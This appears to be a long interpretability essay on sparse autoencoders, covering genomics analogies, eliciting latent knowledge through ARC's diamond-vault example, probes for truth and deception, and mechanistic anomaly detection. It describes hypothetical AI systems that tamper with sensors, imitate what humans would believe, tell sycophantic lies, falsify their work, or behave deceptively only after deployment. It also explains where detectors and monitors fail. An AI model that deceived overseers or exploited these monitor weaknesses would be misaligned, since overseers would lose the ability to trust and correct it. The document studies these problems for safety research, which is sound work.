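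Biologists have large, curated databases of gene sets, while Bloom and Lin had to improvise their token sets. Someone still has to guess in advance which sets matter, so the method brings back some of the hypotheses that a data-first approach is meant to postpone. Running many tests also produces false positives. With 5,000 latents and five sets, about 1,250 of the 25,000 tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Bloom and Lin did not correct for this and used the scores only to choose which latents to inspect.

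### A sequence has a right answer

Each position in a DNA strand holds one of four letters, so if two laboratories sequence the same strand and disagree about a letter, at least one of them has made a mistake. Sparse autoencoder dictionaries have no such standard, because when a wider dictionary splits a latent in two, the original latent and the pair that replaces it may both be reasonable descriptions of the same activations.

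Genes are a better comparison for SAE features than DNA letters are, because biologists also disagree about where one gene ends and another begins, and a single gene can produce several proteins. But biologists agree on the sequence of letters they are dividing into genes, while researchers who compare SAE dictionaries share only the activations, which don't come in discrete pieces.

Bloom took two practical tests from the analogy. One is to put the output back into the system it came from and see whether the system still works. He reasoned that nobody can be sure a sequencing machine works if its output is too inaccurate to work when put back into bacteria. One or two wrong letters can kill a bacterium. His own dictionaries did only moderately well on the equivalent test. Replacing the activations at a single layer of GPT-2 Small with their reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.3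 to as much as 3.57. A reader observed that a rise of 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between public models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters, although that comparison used different text. Bloom then proposed calling the results good only in comparison with earlier ones.

Other readers disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that narrow uses such as monitoring or lie detection don't require a dictionary that preserves the model's full performance. Another replied that good results on a narrow set of inputs prove little. With few enough inputs, a researcher could call the whole activation a single feature and reconstruct it perfectly, but the explanation would fail on new prompts. A narrow tool can still be useful if its users test it on the inputs they care about. The objection is harder to answer for deception, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger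 it.

Biologists routinely run a sequencing method many times, and Bloom's other test is whether many dictionaries for one model give very similar results. Paulo and Belrose later found that fewer than half of the latents matched between two runs, so sparse autoencoders don't yet pass this test for individual latents.

### Activity is not function

About 2 per cent of human DNA codes for proteins, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. In 2012 ENCODE, a consortium that catalogues the working parts of the genome, assigned a biochemical function to 80 per cent of it. A stretch of DNA could qualify if, for example, cells copied it into RNA or certain proteins bound to it.

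Critics such as the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur objected that DNA can do these things without helping the organism. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves only about a tenth of the human genome. Another biologist, Sean Eddy, proposed putting random DNA into a cell and making the same measurements. He expected much of it to look active as well.

Heap and colleagues effectively ran Eddy's control on language models by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the latents often received good labels. A latent that is active on a recognisable kind of text is like a stretch of DNA to which a protein binds. The activity is real and repeatable, but the model may not need it, so ablating the latent gives better evidence of a function.

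A reader of the Neuronpedia announcement raised a related concern, that a dictionary might describe the structure of the text rather than that of the network. The respondent cited the difference Bricken and colleagues saw between trained and random models, but acknowledged that the question is hard to settle. Training encourages a model to represent the structure of its text, so finding that structure in the latents is compatible with both explanations.

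### From a parts list to a treatment

The history of sickle cell disease shows that knowing a disease's cause can still leave researchers far from a cure. In the 1950s, biologists traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment only in 2023, and it leaves that change in place. It disables a stretch of non-coding DNA that keeps another gene, BCL11A, active in developing red blood cells. With less BCL11A, the body resumes making the form of haemoglobin it used before birth.

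The catalogue mattered here because genome-wide surveys had drawn attention to BCL11A. But researchers also had to learn how this gene controls haemoglobin and find a way to edit it safely. If neural networks are similar, the best place to intervene may not be the latent whose label matches the problem. Editing neural networks safely is also an unsolved problem. Ho said that Goodfire could steer models in some situations, but couldn't yet make precise edits that keep the model usable and have no unintended side effects.

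### Models trained on DNA

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to study models trained on biological data. Nobody has an independent list of the concepts a language model should contain, but biologists have annotated genomes and the results of experiments in which they switched genes off. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, an essay by the computer scientist Ihor Kendiukhov, argues that biology therefore offers "the ground truth that language lacks".

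The best-known case is Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence and has up to 40 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) describes a BatchTopK autoencoder for layer 26 of the model. Some latents tracked stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and others tracked the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Still others tracked the spirals and sheets that parts of a protein fold into, even though the model was trained only on DNA.

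Mukherjee, in *contrastive feature search*, points out that the researchers reversed the usual order of labelling latents by starting with a known concept and looking for a latent to match it. This finds known biology efficiently. However, the partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues also matched concepts well, so a match needs further testing. The method also leaves out latents that match nothing known. Ho hopes that some of these represent undiscovered biology, but he acknowledges that they may only be steps in the model's computation.

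*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested Evo 2's latents on 55 evaluations of human genomic concepts, using the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A latent that finds 70 per cent of the relevant positions and is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.7. The latents were more interpretable than the model's raw activations in 42 of the 55 evaluations, and in 26 of these they scored above 0.7. This is good evidence that the dictionary makes biological concepts easier to find, but a probe that combines many dimensions of the activation could still be a better detector than a latent.

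*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes, tested the latent that the Evo 2 researchers had associated with such DNA on new genomes. In some, the latent was active in the right regions and almost nowhere else, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A neural network classifier that used Evo 2 scored 0.680. The latent did well for something learned without labels, but a researcher who saw only the genomes where it worked well would have overestimated its reliability.

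Latents can be more useful when they reveal something nobody was trying to detect. *Decode-gLM* trained autoencoders on another DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer, and found latents for more than 100 kinds of biological annotation. One matched a regulatory sequence from a human virus, even though the model's developers had left viral genomes out of the training data. The researchers traced this to viral DNA contaminating the reference databases. They also checked a model with random weights, and concluded that the latents reflected what Nucleotide Transformer had learned in training. This is probably the clearest success for Sharkey's data-first approach in biology so far, though it depended on someone recognising the viral sequence and knowing that it shouldn't be there.

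### Models trained on cells

Other biological models learn from the activity of genes in individual cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. To label a latent, he took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and tested whether they overlapped with known gene sets more than expected by chance, this time correcting for false positives. Between 29 and 59 per cent of the latents matched at least one set, depending on the model and layer. One latent in Geneformer, for example, responded most strongly to genes involved in cell division.

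Two of the headline figures reflect the method more than the models. Kendiukhov reports that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70, but that total is the sum of the latents from 18 separate layers. Each layer has about four latents per dimension, which is the width he chose for the dictionaries.

He also reports that 99.8 per cent of the latents are invisible to an older statistical method, because they don't closely match any of the 50 main axes it finds in each layer. But very few of them could have matched. If the latents in a layer were all at right angles to each other, each axis could have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with at most two of them, so 50 axes could match at most 100 of the roughly 4,600 latents. About 98 per cent would then count as invisible whatever the model had learned.

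The ablation results are more informative. Kendiukhov ablated 50 well-annotated latents in Geneformer, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed for genes in the matching set and for all other genes. The typical effect on the matching genes was 2.36 times as large as on the others. scGPT showed no such difference, but in that experiment he had to give every gene the same activity level, which probably weakened the result.

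He then tested whether Geneformer had learned how genes control one another. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov used data from an experiment that had suppressed genes in real cells, and compared the latents in those cells with the latents in untreated ones. Suppressing a gene significantly changed at least one latent for 92 of the 100 genes tested. Of those 100, 48 code for transcription factors with known targets. The latents that changed corresponded to those targets for only 3 of the 48. The model's activations reflect that the cell has changed, but the latents show very little about which gene controls which, a result Kendiukhov calls "minimal causal regulatory logic".

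The result is plausible because a model can learn that two genes tend to be active together without learning that one controls the other. Kendiukhov attributes it to Geneformer rather than the autoencoder. When he retrained the dictionary on cells from more tissues, the number of successes rose only from 3 to 5, with little overlap between the two sets. An earlier study of the model's attention weights had also found patterns of joint activity but no distinct sign of regulation.

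These checks don't fully rule out the autoencoder as the cause. The retraining changed the data but kept the same width and number of active latents. On average, only 2.5 latents responded to each suppressed gene, which leaves little to compare with a list of targets, and the database of known targets is incomplete. A supervised probe might still find information about gene regulation that these dictionaries missed. Biologists could see the gap because they had a list of targets. Researchers have no such list for most of what a language model might represent, so a missing latent could mean either that the model lacks the information or that the dictionary failed to capture it.

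## Eliciting latent knowledge

The lack of a list of right answers matters most when a model has worked out something that people can't check. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in such cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using a story about a diamond in a vault.

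### The vault

The vault is full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

This search does not favour plans that keep the diamond over plans that only make the camera show one. A plan might let a robber replace the diamond with a fake, or put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. People would watch the predicted video, see a diamond and approve the plan. More cameras would help for a while, but a powerful enough search might find a plan that makes every camera show a diamond.

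Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering. It correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the robber has taken it, so the tampering must affect its computation somewhere. They therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

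### Two reporters with the same training loss

People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would answer perfectly on these scenes. A direct translator looks up what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into words. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in the room, the translator searches those records for the diamond. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them.

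| Scene | Picture shows a diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Yes | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| Theft in full view | No | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Theft behind an obvious fake screen | Yes | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Theft with hidden tampering | Yes | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last scene, which people would label wrongly. Adding that scene to the training data would therefore reward the human simulator. Ordinary labelling mistakes would also reward it, because it reproduces them.

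Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favor an honest reporter over one that imitates a human observer, and for cases where each method would fail. In one method, a trusted person could stage tampering that other people would miss, then supply the correct answer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The trusted person exploits one, while a typical observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

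Other proposals penalise a reporter based on how it works. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But if the predictor represents the room as atoms, finding the diamond among them could be more complicated than imitating a person.

Another option is to penalise reporters that rely on the final stages of the predictor's computation, because the predictor must compute where the diamond is before it can predict the picture. In the counterexample, a robber disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point the theft is still uncertain, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter can save computation by answering with what people will believe.

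The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describes the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator can give different answers about two worlds that look identical on camera. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers.

These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. ARC wanted a method that would work whatever form the predictor took, so a single plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal. Whether ordinary training would produce a translator or a simulator is an empirical question.

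### Reading the vault through latents

Most of these proposals try to choose between reporters without knowing what the predictor's internal activity means. A sparse autoencoder might supply that information. Researchers would train one on the predictor's activations, at a point where the predictor has computed the events but not yet the video. Using scenes they understand, they would look for latents whose activity depends on whether the diamond is there, and test them with near misses and ablations, as Riggs did for his LaTeX latent. They could then read these latents directly when the system proposes a plan nobody understands, or train a reporter that receives only these latents. A human simulator needs the predicted video, so a reporter that receives only the diamond's position couldn't compute what a person would see.

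This works only if the predictor represents the diamond's location in a form that people can recognise. The argument about tampering shows that the predictor has this information, but the information could be scattered across thousands of variables that match no human concept. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They worry most about cases where the model's concepts differ from ours without being more detailed or more general.

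The autoencoder also needs a latent for the information. Well-hidden tampering is probably rare in the training data, and rare features often have no latent, as the missing London boroughs showed. Even in artificial data, most of the designs Korznikov and colleagues tested missed the great majority of features. Absorption could be worse than a missing latent, because a latent labelled "camera tampering" might fail to activate when an attack corrupts the camera's memory, and anyone who read it would conclude that the camera was working.

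Researchers also have to identify the right latent without labels for the hard cases. Suppose they find three candidates, one for the diamond being on the pedestal, one for the picture showing a diamond, and one for a viewer believing that the diamond is safe. All three are active on a quiet night and inactive during an open theft. The obvious fake screen rules out the picture latent, which stays active even though everyone can tell the diamond is gone. But no scene that people can label correctly separates the other two latents.

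An intervention might distinguish a latent that represents the diamond from one that represents a human's belief about it. In an ordinary scene, the diamond causes the picture, and the picture causes the belief. Ablating the diamond latent should therefore remove the diamond from the predicted picture, while ablating the belief latent should leave the picture unchanged. This test needs no examples of hidden tampering, but it could fail to detect a latent that tracks the diamond in ordinary scenes and something else in strange ones.

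Finally, what the model knows has to be distinct from what people would say. This may be easier in the vault than in a chatbot. Representing viewers' beliefs does little to help a model predict camera images, and a reporter that reads a few latents is too simple to infer those beliefs. A language model learns from text that people wrote, which depends on both the facts and people's beliefs about them. It therefore probably represents both, and the intervention test is less decisive because changing either can change the output.

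### Looking for truth without labels

The best-known early attempt to find a model's knowledge without labels used probes, not sparse autoencoders. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They took yes-or-no questions and recorded the model's activations for each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They then subtracted the average "yes" activation from the first group and the average "no" activation from the second, so that a probe couldn't simply detect the word. The probe turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

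L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes it for answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method finds a direction that separates the two answers but doesn't identify which end means "true", so someone has to decide that afterwards. On average, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

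However, the loss does not measure truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that other properties can satisfy it just as well if they hold for exactly one answer in each pair. They added the word "banana" to one version of each question and "shed" to the other at random, and the probe learned to detect which word was present. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe often tracked her opinion instead of the truth.

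The Alice result is a small example of ELK's central difficulty. A viewer would believe exactly one of "yes" and "no", just as exactly one of them is true, so checking for consistency can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI got more encouraging results by using some labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), they fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that tends to rank examples backwards scores below 0.5.

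The best probe closed 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those in its training data. Mallen and colleagues also tried a separate route to ELK, flagging Bob's prompts as anomalies.

A model can therefore give a wrong answer while a simple probe still recovers the right one from its activations. But these models had learned to state the truth whenever Alice was in the prompt, so their training clearly favored continuing to compute it. Hidden tampering in the vault is a harder case, because the model may never have had to state the correct answer in a similar situation.

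### Latents against raw activations

Neither study shows whether probes would work better on latents than on raw activations, but there is good reason to expect it. A probe on raw activations has thousands of weights and can exploit any pattern that happens to separate the training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn something irrelevant.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence implies another. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at the last token of each text. For the latent probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those latents alone.

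To make the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who has five ordinary methods for raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network, and picks the one that does best on validation data for each task. They then added the latent probes to the choices and checked whether performance improved on new test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

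They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured latents. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and assigned random labels to up to half of the training examples. On average, latents gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

Ordinary logistic regression also did better overall when the test data differed from the training data. In a task to recognise the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. The latent's label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limit.

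Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for latents in detecting questions related to biology. Its researchers took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, the share on which latents won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But Anthropic had compared the latents with the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations, which is a weak baseline because individual coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. Against a better baseline, which learned how much attention to give each token, the latents' share of wins dropped to 8.7 per cent. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which latents looked promising at first but lost their advantage once the researchers had built a strong baseline.

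Better dictionaries might change the result, but there is little evidence for this so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, from the original ReLU autoencoder to the Matryoshka version, and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### The DeepMind results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a problem more directly related to safety. The task was to detect whether a user intends harm, even when the request contains a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. The data also included harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how many words a harmful instruction contains. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and ran the main test on 3,850 examples from other sources, with different jailbreaks and disguises.

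A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. No single latent could fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but its performance dropped when the jailbreaks changed. The researchers had expected the opposite from a probe with fewer, more meaningful inputs. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

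Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction instead of on selected latents. Its AUROC was only 0.0018 below that of a probe on the original activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 below on unfamiliar data. Some of the information that helped the original probe generalise was apparently in the reconstruction error. If the same happened in the vault, answers read from the latents might be right on every scene people can check, even though the latents lacked the information needed to detect hidden tampering.

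The poor result has several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the concepts that matter. A probe may also be able to use latents for irrelevant patterns as easily as latents for relevant ones. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes, and were no longer sure that even a perfect dictionary should beat a linear probe. They still gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing their own results and other groups' failures on practical tasks.

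The latents did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version, only the harmless set contained questions, and one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks. The researchers removed such clues before the final comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar flaws, but showed that one can also find them by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe.

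### What the comparison leaves open

Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position* that such tests use latents for the wrong job. They think latents may be a poor way to act on a concept people have already chosen but a powerful way to discover concepts nobody had thought of. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it helps only partly with ELK, because people in the vault example already know what they want to ask. Discovery would help if it turned up an unexpected latent for, say, a corrupted camera memory.

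Some studies do report better classification with latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that one set of positive results compared latents only with raw activations at the last token, a baseline that Kantamneni and colleagues showed to be too weak in some cases. But the studies also used different models and data, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

Inspecting the latents a probe uses can sometimes improve the probe. On two of three tasks where latents had transferred badly, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by the relevance of their labels. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change of data, so irrelevant latents were probably not the main cause of those losses.

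The tests on unfamiliar data are the most relevant to ELK, where people label easy cases and need answers about hard ones. They give no reason to prefer latents to raw activations for this step. They also don't show that linear probes solve ELK, because people can usually recognise harmful intent, and the researchers knew the right answer for every test case.

### When truth and the expected answer come apart

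*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a probe against a human simulator. The researchers trained linear probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The researchers then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. They asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. The probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

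Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the settings together, and it did about as well as the best specialised probes. So the model does have a direction that separates true from sycophantic answers, but the researchers needed labelled sycophantic lies to find it. For the vault, the equivalent data would be labelled examples of hidden tampering, which nobody has.

The separation also seems to depend on post-training, the stage that turns a model of ordinary text into a chatbot. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original Llama 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that worked before post-training would need retesting afterwards.

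Another of their tests shows that the results depend heavily on how a lie is defined. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a user would expect false statements, and they labeled a *true* statement as the lie. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for the expected answer should score near 1. The actual scores were about 0.55, which matches neither. The probe trained on all settings did well here too, but in this case it had learned to follow the user's expectations, which is the wrong thing to report about a diamond.

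*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) isolates the same ambiguity in a simple game. The model has a secret bit and must tell the truth about it to an ally and the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a "truth" probe trained only on them may have learned either one. On conversations with rivals, such probes scored close to zero at the model's final layer, ranking nearly everything backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The truth was still readable in the activations, but the ally conversations alone had not determined which property the probe would read.

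Latents could help show what a probe responds to. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into the contributions of 16,384 latents. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, then ranked the latents by how closely each one's writing direction matched the probe, and separately by how much a small change in the latent would affect the answer. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating latents that ranked high on both measures changed the answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating latents that matched only the probe changed the answer for about 6 per cent, and ablating random ones for 1 per cent.

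A monitor can read different latents from the ones that produce the answer, but there is less reason to expect a signal to stay accurate in a new situation if it plays little part in the model's computation. Even ablating the influential latents did not make the model honest. Across 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not improve.

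### Detecting lies in practice

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, repeated the comparison between latents and raw activations for deception. They trained probes on Gemma 2 27B with 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced in several settings. The results for logistic regression, as AUROC, were:

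| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a user as part of a game | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Giving wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous answers | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Latents were no better than raw activations, and neither worked well. When the researchers instead trained a probe on part of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question about deception, it scored between 0.61 and 0.92 with either representation. The latents therefore still contained much of the relevant information, and the main difficulty was generalising from one kind of lie to another.

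The last row of the table is especially close to ELK, because the words alone may not reveal the lie. "I do not know the answer" is honest if the model doesn't know and a lie if it does. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this knowledge directly, without training on any lies. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details of real places. They put the same two denials after every question and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones to get a "knowledge direction".

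They then tested this direction on replies that were identical word for word, including 78 lies and 112 honest denials from Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with random directions, the knowledge direction separated the lies from the honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. This is probably the most promising of these results for ELK, because the method used no labelled lies and the wording of the replies could not reveal which were lies. But the direction may partly reflect the kind of question rather than the model's knowledge. A classifier given only the text of the questions could tell the answerable ones from the others 95 per cent of the time. A second set of more closely matched questions reduced this to 86 per cent, and the direction built from them passed all 11 tests the researchers had set in advance.

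A detector with a good AUROC can also perform poorly in practice, because a monitor that checks millions of replies can tolerate very few false alarms. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset. Each of the six detectors they compared at these thresholds missed more than half of the lies on every model. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a similar problem in detecting AI agents that falsify their work. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8 per cent of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

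The vault would need a much better detector than any of these, because its AI system searches for plans that look good to people. Suppose the search considers a thousand plans that involve hidden tampering, and a detector catches 99 per cent of them. Ten plans get past it, and the system could carry out any of them.

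## Mechanistic anomaly detection

A reporter that answers questions about the vault has to find the internal signal that means "the diamond is there", but people can't label the cases that would distinguish that signal from the alternatives. In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers first collect trusted situations, in which the camera shows a diamond and people are sure the diamond is really there. They then work out why the model predicts that picture. When the model predicts the same picture for a new plan, they check whether that explanation still applies. If it doesn't, they flag the plan, even if nobody can tell what is wrong with it.

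### The normal reason

Suppose the model simulates the vault in physical detail. On trusted inputs, it predicts an unchanging picture because light reaches the camera from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If the robber instead feeds the camera a recording, light from the pedestal no longer affects the picture. In both cases the original explanation fails, even though the predicted video is what people hoped to see. ARC suspects that no robber could steal the diamond and still keep it on camera for the normal reason.

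Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) looks for unusual processing inside a model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A model may process a strange input in its usual way, or an ordinary-looking input in a new way. Christiano illustrates the second case with a deceptive model whose goal is to produce paperclips. During training, it predicts videos accurately as a strategy for survival. After deployment, it gives deliberately false predictions to help a robot rebellion. If a detector flagged the change, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case, provided the shutdown did not itself cause a disaster.

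### What counts as an explanation

The proposal needs a definition of "explanation" that a computer can apply. Christiano wanted an explanation based on the model's weights and the kinds of input it receives. An explanation based on the model's training doesn't help. In one sense, the model predicts a stable diamond because it learned from real videos, in which diamonds stay where they are, but training on real videos explains all of its accurate predictions, including those about tampered cameras.

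Nobody expects to prove such things about a large network. ARC therefore hoped to formalise heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without proving it and can be overturned by further arguments. Filan (2023) explains, in the introduction to an interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, that a formal theory of such arguments might define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically.

These arguments start from a presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to connect them. Suppose each of two cameras shows the diamond on 90 per cent of nights. If the cameras were independent, both would show it on 81 per cent of nights. If they always agree, both show it on 90 per cent, and the extra 9 percentage points need an explanation. On trusted nights, the explanation is that both cameras are filming the same diamond. If someone tampers with both cameras,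 they still agree, but for a different reason.

A real model may make the same prediction for many reasons, and even a carefully chosen trusted set may include some unnoticed tampering. ARC proposed choosing a small ε that is larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad reason. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the model's behaviour on the trusted set might then be the full set of good reasons. A new input passes only if every such set explains the model's prediction on it.

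For example, let ε be 1 per cent, and suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted cases for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of cases | Share explained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 5% |
| The lock stops a thief | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Unnoticed tampering | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The first two reasons explain more than 99 per cent of the cases without tampering, so the method flags a new case of tampering. It can't leave out the lock, so it doesn't flag a case in which the lock stops a thief. But if the lock had mattered in only 0.4 per cent of the trusted cases, the method could have left it out too, and would then have flagged cases in which the lock worked.

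ARC thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible. One plausible approach, in its view, was to learn a model's features and use them to work backwards through the model. Sparse autoencoders might help with this. ARC also suggested starting with easier problems, such as detecting whether a character in a story gives a wrong answer because the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly or because it predicts that the character would lie.

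### Distance from trusted activations

Most experiments have used a simpler method that doesn't explain the model's behaviour. Researchers assume that an unusual process will produce unusual activations. They fit a distribution to the activations on trusted inputs and measure how far a new activation is from it.

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the new activation, μ is the average trusted activation, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In one dimension, the result is the number of standard deviations between h and the average. In higher dimensions, the formula also accounts for correlations between coordinates.

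Suppose two coordinates each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. But the coordinates usually rise and fall together, so (2, 2) is fairly normal and (2, −2) is very unusual. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9.

This measure works best when the trusted activations form one roughly oval cloud. Another measure, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the trusted activations are around the new one with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours, so it is better suited to activations that form several separate groups.

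### What latents could add

In Logan Riggs's 2023 sketch, trusted inputs activate latents A, B and C, while strange inputs activate B, C and D. The sketch relies on each latent being either active or inactive.

To turn this into a score, suppose A, B and C are each active on 90 per cent of trusted inputs, D is active on 0.1 per cent, and all four are independent. The probabilities of the two patterns are then

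A, B, C active and D inactive: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.999 ≈ 0.73

B, C, D active and A inactive: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00008

The score is the negative logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum with one term for each latent:

| Pattern | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| B, C, D | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 6.91 | 9.4 |

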